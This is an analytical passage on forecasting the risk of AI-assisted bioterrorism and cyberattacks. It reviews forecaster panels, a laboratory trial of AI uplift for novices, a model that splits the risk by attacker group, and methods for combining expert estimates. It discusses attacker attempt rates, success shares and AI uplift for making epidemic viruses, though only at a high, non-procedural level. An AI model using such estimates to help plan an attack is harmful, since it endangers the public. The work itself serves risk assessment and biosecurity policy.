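The 12% forecast for people without AI was reasonable. If that had been the true chance of success, there would still have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The 27% forecast for people with AI was plainly wrong, because at that rate the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The superforecasters' 16% forecast fits the result better, but the chance of so few successes would still be less than 0.5%.

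Superforecasters were closer than virologists on both numbers, but the evidence that the groups really differ is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's success rate with everyone else's and got a p-value of 0.065. If the groups had the same views, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 6.5% of the time. For superforecasters against all the specialists together, the p-values were 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without it. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their data, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the draws, which is suggestive but could well be due to chance. There were only 17 virologists, and all of them were predicting a single trial.

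The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The main result of 0.8 and the combined estimate of 1.4 are both closer to the virologists' figure. But the virologists badly misjudged how many beginners would succeed at all, perhaps because they no longer remember how hard the work was at first. Both mistakes matter because a risk model needs the starting rate as well as the uplift.

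The 2025 panel underestimated how soon AI would answer virology questions as well as the best virologists, while the later panel overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory trial. Organisers therefore can't correct these panels simply by raising or lowering every figure for AI. The virology scenario in the 2025 survey arrived years earlier than forecast, but the trial suggests that it was less dangerous than the specialists had supposed, at least with regard to novices.

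### How the trial changed the risk estimates

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the trial and asked again about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change for a result that surprised most of them, but it may be about right. The trial studied only novices, and novices with chatbots account for only part of the total risk of an epidemic, which also comes from trained scientists, state programmes and careless laboratories.

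Another answer shows how much weight the forecasters gave to novices. They imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, and their median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If AI made novices five times as dangerous and changed nothing else, and novices accounted for a share s of the original risk, then

1 + 4s = 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so s ≈ 1/3.

The calculation is crude, because a fivefold effect on novices would also suggest that AI had become more useful to experts, which would make the implied share smaller. But it shows why even a trial result that large would raise the total by much less than a factor of five.

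The range of estimates also narrowed notably between the two surveys. In the first, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. Before replying again, the forecasters had seen both the result of the trial and one another's predictions. Some may have changed their estimates because they learned something about novices, and others because they noticed that they were far from the group. To separate these two effects, the organisers would have had to show some forecasters only the result and others only the predictions.

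The forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately did not see the risk very differently from the others. The 15 most accurate, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists, lowered their median estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. The middle half of their original estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, which suggests that people who agree about what beginners will manage in a laboratory can still disagree greatly about the chance of an epidemic.

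Much of that remaining disagreement must come from the parts of the estimate that neither check tested. The date of the virology result depends on AI progress, and the volunteers' success depends on human skill and the quality of the models' advice. Nobody needed to know anything about terrorists to predict either one. The CIA analyst could have gotten both questions wrong and still be the best person to ask how many people will try to start an epidemic. The superforecasters did well on the trial, which is a reason to trust them on uplift but only a weak reason to trust them on the attempt rate.

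### Evidence since the trial

The trial's results reflect the AI models available in mid-2025. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million but took four people more than a year of full-time work. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with that year's models.

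Computer-based studies are quicker and tend to find larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on written and coding problems in biology. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The published figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio; the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5, with a wide margin of error. The one exception was a long-answer virology test, on which the group with AI scored 0.53 and the group without it scored 0.58.

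The results of the computer study and the laboratory trial look very different, but they don't contradict each other. On a computer, a novice who gets a correct answer from the model has finished the task, whereas in a laboratory the novice still has to carry it out. A risk estimate based only on the computer study would exaggerate how much the models help novices, while one based only on the trial could miss a real improvement in the models, because poor manual skills limited the volunteers as much as bad advice did.

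The AI companies' own tests are harder to interpret. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was five times. But *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the group without AI scored 25%. Reaching the threshold would therefore have required a score of 125%, which was impossible unless the scale went above 100%. Although the result was below the threshold, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out substantial help to novices.

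In newer reports, developers are more careful about what a written test can prove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranks Beam among the best models on the Virology Capabilities Test. The developers used only the questions without images, on which human experts scored 21.1%, and they state that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. By then, scores above the virologists' were no longer unusual. The 2025 panel had treated such a result as a warning sign, but it can no longer serve as one because it doesn't distinguish one leading model from the next.

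AI help for trained people may matter more than help for novices, because trained people start much closer to success. Righetti considers trials with experts essential, but expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Without such trials, a panel's estimate of what AI adds to a skilled group will depend on written exercises and the panelists' own judgement.

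Parry and colleagues report one forecast that others can check. Their forecasters expect 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if the Active Site trial is repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it is repeated in 2030. They expect this very slow increase even though their field had recently been surprised by how fast AI improves on tests. A repeat of the same size may be too small to test this forecast, because in a group of 77 the difference between 7% and 11% is about three people.

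## Splitting the risk into parts to see where intelligence matters

The headline figures from Lugar's survey and the 2025 survey mix beliefs about terrorists with beliefs about biology. Righetti's model separates the two, so it can show roughly how much secret intelligence about terrorists would change the final estimate. The model covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

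### The formula and the baseline

Righetti counts only people who could afford the equipment and sorts them into three groups by education. For each group, he estimates four inputs:

- the number of people (A);
- the share who could do the laboratory work if nobody interfered (L);
- the share of those able people who would also get past practical obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police (O);
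- the attempt rate, here the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year (R).

The other two inputs are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic (E) and the number of deaths if it does (D). He uses the same values of these for all three groups. The formula is

yearly risk = E × the sum of (A × L × O × R) over the three groups,

and multiplying the yearly risk by D gives the expected deaths per year.

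| Group | People | Technically able | Not stopped | Would try, per million a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or maths | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The last column adds up to about 0.0081 releases a year, or one every 120 years or so. With a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic, the yearly risk is

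0.0081 × 20% ≈ 0.16%.

The report gives 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The small difference probably comes from rounding and from the simulations that produced the published figure, which draw each input many times from a range of plausible values.

The gap for deaths is larger. Multiplying 0.16% by the model's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,000 a year, but the report gives 2,000, which is the median of the simulations. An expected number of deaths should be the average, which a few very large simulated epidemics pull upwards. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the reported range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of 8,000 or 9,000. On the same assumption, the average yearly probability would be about 0.35%, more than twice the median. Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about how many biologists would try, so better intelligence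 could lower the average even if it confirmed Righetti's central guess.

The report's summary tables label O as the share who would be "caught or stopped", which is the opposite of its meaning in the text. Both readings give a baseline risk of about 0.18%, but in the AI scenario below, taking the label literally gives 2.7%, while the report gives 1.05%. O must therefore be the share who succeed. The difference matters for deciding whom to watch, because biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk on the correct reading but only a third on the literal one.

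The report also gives inconsistent values for O in the two less-trained groups: 26% in its detailed tables, 33% in its summary and 50% at one point in the text. This has little effect, since even 50% would raise the baseline to only 0.20%.

### What AI changes in the model

Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and helps people write attack plans that a government-appointed panel rates as satisfactory. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no such gain among novices, so the scenario does not describe those models.

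| Group | Technically able | Not stopped | Would try, per million a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0121 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or maths | 11% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.0343 |
| Everyone else | 1% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.0104 |

The sum is now 0.0568 releases a year, which gives a yearly risk of about 1.1%.

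Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the attempt rate would double in the two less-trained groups. He expects more people to try once success looks more likely, which no laboratory trial can test. Without the doubling, the risk would reach only 0.7%. He leaves O unchanged even though the scenario includes help with planning. He reasons that AI would help people with the practical obstacles, but that this would be roughly offset because many of the newly able people would be less talented than those who could have succeeded without it.

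AI also changes who accounts for most of the risk. In the baseline, most of it comes from 150,000 biologists, many of whom work in institutions where colleagues might notice something wrong. In the AI scenario, almost four-fifths comes from the other 220 million people. An intelligence agency can't know much about so many people, so while AI raises the risk, it may also make classified files a poorer guide to it.

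### How far secrets could move the estimate

Outsiders can't easily check one of Righetti's inputs, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, because he relied partly on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker. But he got this information from scientists, and a former intelligence official probably wouldn't have learned it on the job.

Intelligence agencies are most likely to have better information about the attempt rate and the share of plotters who get past the authorities. Changing these inputs in the baseline has the following effects:

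| Change to the baseline | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.16% |
| Attempt rate ten times higher in every group | 1.6% |
| Attempt rate ten times higher among biologists only | 1.2% |
| Attempt rate ten times lower in every group | 0.016% |
| The authorities and suppliers stop nobody | 0.34% |
| Only 5% of able attackers get through | 0.017% |

Changing the attempt rate can greatly raise or lower the estimate. Classified information about policing can lower the estimate about as much, but can at most double it, because the model already assumes that police fail to stop many attackers.

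Splitting the risk this way helps explain why the hypothetical CIA analyst put the yearly risk at 2%. If she accepts the rest of the model, she must believe that people try about 12 times as often as Righetti assumes, because the risk would be only 0.34% even if nobody ever stopped an able attacker. That would mean 3.7 attempts per million biologists a year, just above the top of his 90% range. If organisers asked her for the attempt rate directly, they would learn what she disagreed about but not her reasons.

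Anyone who asks a former official about the number of attempts should also ask her what share were stopped, because one secret can change both inputs. Suppose the files show ten times as many attempts as the model assumes, but the police stopped all the additional ones. The share who get through is then ten times lower, so the risk stays at 0.16%. If the former official gave only the higher attempt rate, the risk would look ten times higher than her evidence implied.

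Experience may help with another part of the model, even without classified access. To estimate technical success, Righetti has to guess how long people keep trying. He assumes that about half drop out each time the length of the effort doubles, so of those who put in a month, 16% last six months and 8% last a year. Among his public sources, case studies, mostly of bomb plots, suggest that 5% to 45% last a year, while the 2025 survey suggests about 5%. Someone who spent a career tracking plots could reasonably have a better idea than a virologist of how soon plotters give up.

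### The public evidence on attempts

Righetti estimates the attempt rate by comparing several rough methods, and he names it as one of the places where his evidence is weakest. It is also the only one of the six inputs for which he notes that national security agencies may have private data.

One method starts from a database of people who pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which lists 13 cases involving biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A researcher who examined past cases judged that about two involved science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic disease if they had been able to. Righetti converts this to roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year.

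He also uses the 32 publicly listed plots to kill US presidents since the Second World War, which he converts to about 0.1 per million. That looks too high, because he divides the plots by 400 million person-years, and the US population lives through that many in little more than a year. Using the whole population since 1945 would give about 0.002 per million, though he may have meant to count only some Americans, such as science graduates. With the lower figure, his final estimate of 0.03 for science graduates would be above both historical comparisons.

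Public records miss cases, which is a good reason to go above these estimates. Ricin is a poison that doesn't spread from person to person. The public record shows about eight US incidents involving it this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was more than ten a year, over 30 times as many. US police forces do not have to report every ideologically motivated crime they prevent, and they may keep some cases quiet. But ricin is far easier to obtain than an epidemic virus, so the same undercount may not apply to attacks with such a virus.

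Participants in the 2025 survey gave much higher rates, from about 1 to 100 attempts per million biologists a year. The top of that range can't be right if the rest of the model is roughly correct, because it would mean two successful releases a year by biologists alone. Righetti suspects that some participants misunderstood the question, and he gives their answers less weight than his historical comparisons.

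The model also implies a number that people with classified access could compare with their files. If the attempt rates apply to everyone in each group, including the great majority who would fail, the number of attempts worldwide is

150,000 × 0.3/million + 20 million × 0.03/million + 200 million × 0.01/million ≈ 2.6 a year.

That is about 26 attempts in a decade, three-quarters of them by people without a science degree. Over 30 years, science graduates alone would make 18 attempts, but the public cases include only about two. Either most attempts stay hidden or the assumed rates are too high for people with little chance of success.

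If intelligence agencies notice one attempt in ten, they should know of two or three from the past decade, and the chance that they know of none is about 7%. A reviewer who had seen all the relevant files and found no cases would therefore have a fairly good reason to lower the estimated attempt rate. But one country's files cover only part of the world, and if agencies notice just one attempt in a hundred, finding no cases would be very little reason to lower it.

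### The eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. The specialists were Gary Ackerman, Sarah Carter, Rocco Casagrande, Forrest Crawford, Jon Laurent and Kathleen Vogel. The superforecasters were Nicolò Bagarin, Vidur Kapur, Robert Mahan, Dan Mayland and Kjirste Morrell. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task, and paid each specialist $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. The report doesn't show which reviewer gave which answer.

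He chose specialists whose published work took different positions. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given careful answers in the 2025 survey, and he didn't know their views beforehand. The specialists' short biographies in the report list university, research and consulting jobs but no career in an intelligence service, so the review is weak evidence about what former officials would add.

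The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and his reasons for them. They gave a low and a high value for each input, saw the model's result, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. Righetti also contacted people whose answers contained clear errors or contradictions.

Individual answers differed so much that some pairs of 90% ranges did not overlap. When two ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. The group medians were much closer to Righetti's figures. The median estimate of the yearly risk across all eleven people was 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, compared with his 0.15% and 1.05%.

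Some of this similarity is probably due to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. The participants in the 2025 survey, who had not seen the draft, gave attempt rates for biologists between about three and 300 times Righetti's figure. The reviewers, who had seen the draft, gave ranges much closer to his. His explanations may also have cleared up misunderstandings, which would be an improvement. To separate the two effects, he could have given half of the reviewers his reasons without his numbers.

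The reviewers were not entirely independent of the work either. Righetti thanks Ackerman and Casagrande for discussions or interviews that informed the report. He also based his estimate of the chance of an epidemic partly on a 2016 study by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Casagrande owns. Such connections are normal in a small field, but they are another reason not to count the review as eleven separate confirmations.

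The review was more useful as a check on the model's structure. Several reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably also better than average at overcoming practical obstacles, so Righetti raised O. Readers can judge that correction on its merits, regardless of which numbers the reviewers had seen.

Despite the similar medians, the six specialists and Righetti also disagreed about how much AI would raise the risk. The specialists' median estimate tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while Righetti's rose sevenfold. The specialists expected the number of capable people to grow from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti expected it to grow from 89,000 to 981,000. With only six specialists, the difference could easily be due to chance. But for a company deciding whether a new model needs more safeguards, this difference matters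 more than the close agreement on the baseline.

Readers may not notice that Righetti's report gives two sets of figures. GovAI's web summary says he concludes the risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the full report, those are the reviewers' medians, and his own estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

### States and larger groups

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. This is sensible for a study of uplift, but it leaves out states and organised terrorist groups, which intelligence agencies are best placed to know about. Even Aum Shinrikyo falls outside the study, because more than five people worked on its weapons.

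Larger groups recruit, spend money and communicate internally, which gives the authorities more chances to notice them. Righetti cites figures from Smith and colleagues (2015) showing that lone attackers in the United States went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of terrorist groups. Lone attackers may have done little that was illegal during some of that time, but the difference suggests that agencies see less of the people in Righetti's model than of the people outside it.

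For an organisation, one secret can also outweigh all the base rates. Suppose an agency learns that a well-funded group is certain to try this year, with a 50% chance of technical success and a 67% chance of getting past the authorities. With the model's 20% chance of an epidemic, that group alone adds

50% × 67% × 20% ≈ 6.7%

to the year's risk, about 40 times the baseline for all lone attackers together. Of course, an agency that knew this would try to stop the group, so the 67% would be too high. An open panel would have neither the warning nor any way to know whether the authorities had acted on it.

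The risk from states has to be calculated differently. Few governments have a weapons programme, and technical ability may not be their main obstacle. The risk depends largely on whether leaders would ever use what they have, which can't be estimated by multiplying a large population by a tiny attempt rate. Righetti describes his result as better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from future AI systems, so a panel asked about "any deliberate epidemic" should not treat 0.15% as an estimate of the total.

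### The same problem in cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to turn an AI model's test scores into probabilities. Specialists considered the creation and use of malicious software, one stage of a criminal cyberattack on a large company. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from forecasters in another study. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking puzzles from a test called Cybench, they then estimated the chance of success with an AI that could solve it.

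Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven completed the two-hour workshop. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The published answers to the harder puzzles come from five people in two discussion groups. For the fourth puzzle, the three people in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both people in the other gave 33%. The first group thought that an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second group thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to real operations, which are messier.

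The workshop also shows how hard it is to tell whether people revise an estimate to correct a mistake or to match the group. One participant began with 75% for the easiest puzzle and changed it to 30% after seeing colleagues' answers, which were close to the 25% figure all participants had received. The participant may have misread the question at first or may have deferred to the others.

The panel included people from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the UK AI Security Institute. Any secrets they knew about criminals' plans would hardly have mattered, because the question assumed an attack was already under way. In this respect, the pilot is more like a laboratory trial than a full risk estimate.

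A larger study later that year did include the attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each with four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine of the 43 specialists approached estimated the inputs for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They used the version of the Delphi method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), with a group discussion between two rounds of estimates.

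The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Murray and colleagues also point out that criminals don't publish how many people they employ or how many campaigns they run, and victims often keep quiet. So even for a common crime, public sources have the least information about who attacks and how often.

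For the other eight models, a language model simulated five specialists to estimate AI's effect, and one human specialist checked the estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where the simulated and human panels could be compared, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. These differences also weaken the study's finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest driver of change, because most of the evidence for it comes from the simulated panel.

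One of the eight models covers espionage by the most capable states, where secret intelligence should matter most. The simulated specialists concluded that current AI would reduce the risk, because the tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They lowered each input only a little, but the combined effect on the total was large. AI may hinder some operations in this way, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the language model narrowing the ranges it had been given. They advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions.

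Later work has continued to test whether language models can stand in for expert panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating such simulated panels rather than applying them to a particular risk. A simulated panel can cheaply answer thousands of questions, which no human panel will do. But a language model trained on public text has no more information about hidden attempts than a well-read outsider, and its answers may look more certain because its simulated experts agree too readily.

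Murray and colleagues suggest using a "more privileged dataset" in future, citing a study that drew on incident records from Google and the security firm Mandiant. Much of the hidden evidence about cyberattacks belongs to companies, so researchers could use it without a clearance. The nearest equivalent in biology may be DNA suppliers' records of suspicious orders, but these would miss anyone who gave up or was arrested before ordering.

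## Combining the answers and reading the disagreements

Splitting the risk into parts shows what panelists disagree about, but someone still has to combine their answers into one figure. The choice of method hardly affects that figure when the answers are similar, but if they differ by a factor of a thousand, it can change the result more than the panelists' beliefs about AI do.

### One number from five forecasts

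Suppose five panelists put the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Organisers could combine these answers in several ways:

- The median is the middle answer when all five are in order, here 0.3%.
- The mean is the sum divided by five, or (0.005 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1 + 10) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.3%.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, or (0.005 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 × 10)^(1/5) ≈ 0.27%.

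The mean is almost eight times the median. Specialists in the 2025 survey raised their median only fivefold when they imagined AI matching top virologists, so switching from the median to the mean can change an estimate more than imagining a breakthrough in AI does.

The median does not depend on how high the highest answer is. It stays at 0.3% whether the most worried panelist writes 0.4%, 10% or 90%. If that panelist is the hypothetical former CIA analyst and she knows of a capable group, her answer still counts only as one more above the middle. The same property protects the estimate from careless panelists, but the calculation cannot distinguish their answers from hers.

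The mean has the opposite weakness, because one answer of 10% supplies 88% of the total. If that panelist misread the question, the published figure is mostly a mistake. A reader who accepts the mean of 2.3% is in effect giving each panelist a one-in-five chance of being right. If the reader instead gives the highest forecaster a 2% chance and divides the rest equally among the other four, the average falls to about 0.5%.

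The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high and another ten times too low cancel out. This suits a quantity that people struggle to estimate within a factor of ten, but very low answers can dominate the result. If the panelist with the lowest answer had written 0.00005% instead of 0.005%, the geometric mean would drop to about 0.11%, while the mean would hardly change. A single answer of 0%, which some of Lugar's respondents gave, makes the geometric mean zero. Organisers usually replace zeros with a small number, and the number they choose can change the result.

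When a decision depends on expected deaths, the mean of the panelists' estimates is the natural starting point, because a small chance that the most worried panelist is right adds a lot of expected harm. But the weights need to be justified, and equal weights are hard to justify when one panelist may have read secret reports and another may have confused 1% with 0.01%.

### Weighting panelists by test questions

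In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting panelists' answers by how well they do on a set of test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, usually called seed questions, but the panelists don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the scoring. For each quantity, a panelist gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time.

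Each panelist then gets two scores. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would fit those percentages as badly as the panelist did, or worse. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide one. A panelist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

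Take 20 test questions. Panelist A's ranges miss the true value twice, once on each side, and the other 18 values divide evenly around the middle figures. That is a perfect fit, with a calibration score of 1. Panelist B misses eight times, four on each side. The test statistic is

2 × 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 12.4,

which gives a calibration score of about 0.006. Four misses would have given 0.62, so the penalty rises steeply. Even if B's narrower ranges earn an information score twice as high as A's, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.012. If A puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and B puts it at 2%, the combined estimate is 0.32%. Equal weights would have given 1.15%.

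Cooke's method rewards people for knowing the limits of their knowledge, which reputation and rank do not measure. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which experienced teachers at a technical institute outscored their students on technical questions. It also criticises Cooke and Goossens for comparing the method with equal weighting by the method's own scores, on the same test questions that had set the weights. When Cooke and Abigail Colson later set the weights on some questions and checked them on others, the method still usually did better than equal weighting. Critics also object that results depend on which test questions the organisers choose. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's simpler concern that the weights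 are themselves uncertain, a problem equal weighting avoids.

For AI misuse, the main obstacle is finding suitable test questions. These should resemble the real question, but the organisers of an open panel don't know how many groups have secretly tried to obtain a pathogen, and nobody knows the true probability of an epidemic attack. The organisers could ask about past outbreaks or the number of public arrests for making ricin, but a virologist might do very well on the outbreak questions and know nothing about terrorists. The format also tests whether people can set sensible ranges around ordinary quantities, and someone who does this well may still not be able to tell a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

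A single unexpected event can also affect the answers to many test questions. Suppose ten questions ask for last year's deaths from terrorism in ten neighbouring countries, and an unexpected ceasefire reduced the deaths in all of them. Even a well-calibrated panelist would miss many of the ten. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. He also examined three real social science studies, including one on political violence and one on terrorism and conflict. By his baseline estimate, their 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve this. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

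### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes another method, which needs no test questions or known outcomes. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people get this wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share of "yes" votes is lower. This makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular. The predictions show that the minority understands the majority's mistake, which a vote alone would not reveal.

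Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It has helped less with predictions of future events. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 216 American football games. Among all participants, it picked the winner 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who had scored well on a knowledge test, it was slightly ahead, with 60.2% against 59.0%. It also slightly improved predictions for elections and basketball, though the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight did better in all three studies.

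On a risk panel, organisers can't simply ask whether an attack will happen next year. Someone who believes in a 10% risk would still answer no, and so would everybody else. They could ask instead whether the yearly risk, given current evidence, is above 1%. Suppose that 4 of 20 panelists say yes. Those four expect 30% of the panel to say yes, and the other 16 expect 10%. The average prediction is

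(4 × 30% + 16 × 10%) ÷ 20 = 14%.

The actual share is 20%, so "above 1%" is the surprisingly popular answer, even though four-fifths of the panel rejected it.

That would be the right result if the four were former officials with sound evidence. But they might just be pessimists whom the organisers recruited through groups that worry about pandemics. If the other 16 did not realise how many such people had joined, they would underestimate the "yes" vote in the same way, and the pessimists would win without knowing more than the others. The method can also fail when the four do have sound evidence. If the others know that former officials tend to give high estimates, and so expect 20% of the panel to say yes, the average prediction rises to 22% and "below 1%" wins.

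The method depends on panelists having a reasonable idea of how people would vote if each answer were true. Anyone can guess how Americans would answer a question about Philadelphia, but a virologist has little idea how many former officials would say yes if secret files contained an alarming case, because he or she doesn't know what is in the files or who has read them. People also tend to think that others agree with them, a bias that *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calls the false consensus effect. The method can handle some of this bias, but if a large majority overestimates its size by too much, almost any minority view will look surprisingly popular.

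A lone informed panelist gets little help either. If she is the only one of 20 to say yes, and she predicts that 20% will say yes while the others predict 5%, the average prediction is 5.75%. That is above the actual 5%, so her answer loses. Rutchick and colleagues had a similar problem when only six people called themselves extremely knowledgeable about football, which the researchers considered too few for reliable results.

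Offering several bands of probability instead of one threshold is not safe either. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example with more than two possible answers in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong, even though everybody reasons correctly.

### Why panelists disagree

Neither method shows why the answers differ, and the reason affects how much weight an outlying answer deserves. The table lists the most likely causes and the evidence that would point to each.

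| Cause | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | One panelist has read a report that the others have not | Answers move together when panelists share their evidence |
| Different starting assumptions | One panelist counts only successful attacks, another counts attempts | Panelists agree on what new evidence means but stay equally far apart |
| Different readings of the question | One panelist includes laboratory accidents | Panelists disagree about which imaginary cases would count |
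| Trouble with tiny probabilities | A panelist writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" | The same person gives another answer in a different format |
| Selection into the panel | Organisers recruit through groups that already worry about the risk | A broader sample of the same profession answers differently |

The usual way to test whether people disagree because they know different facts is to have them share their evidence and see whether their answers converge. This fails when some of the evidence is classified, so organisers have to look for indirect signs, such as whether former officials differ from others mainly on the attempt rate. Even when answers converge after an exchange, the cause may be pressure to conform. Forecasters' answers converged after they saw the Active Site results, for example, but they also saw one another's predictions.

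People who start from different assumptions can still disagree after any amount of honest discussion. Suppose one person puts a risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, and both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of seven, about what the former CIA analyst would need to reach her 2%. The first should move to 0.07% and the second to about 6.6%. They agree about what the evidence means, but their answers still differ by a factor of nearly 100. Organisers can identify this kind of disagreement by asking each panelist for a base rate first and an adjustment afterwards.

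People may struggle with tiny probabilities more often than panel reports suggest. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described an experiment with several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 was initially 5%. After the researchers showed them the known probabilities of eight to ten unlikely events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

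The new answers are not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant that the risk was as small as the scale allowed. But a number that falls by a factor of 750,000 after a change in format can't have been a precise belief. Karger's team had not yet tried the same change with specialists or superforecasters, whose first answers on extinction had been on either side of the public's.

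The format can be tested on measured risks. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the odds that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He put the correct figure at around one in 50,000. One case doesn't prove that the format works, but organisers could give every panelist ten such questions before asking about epidemics.

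### The gap in the 2022 tournament

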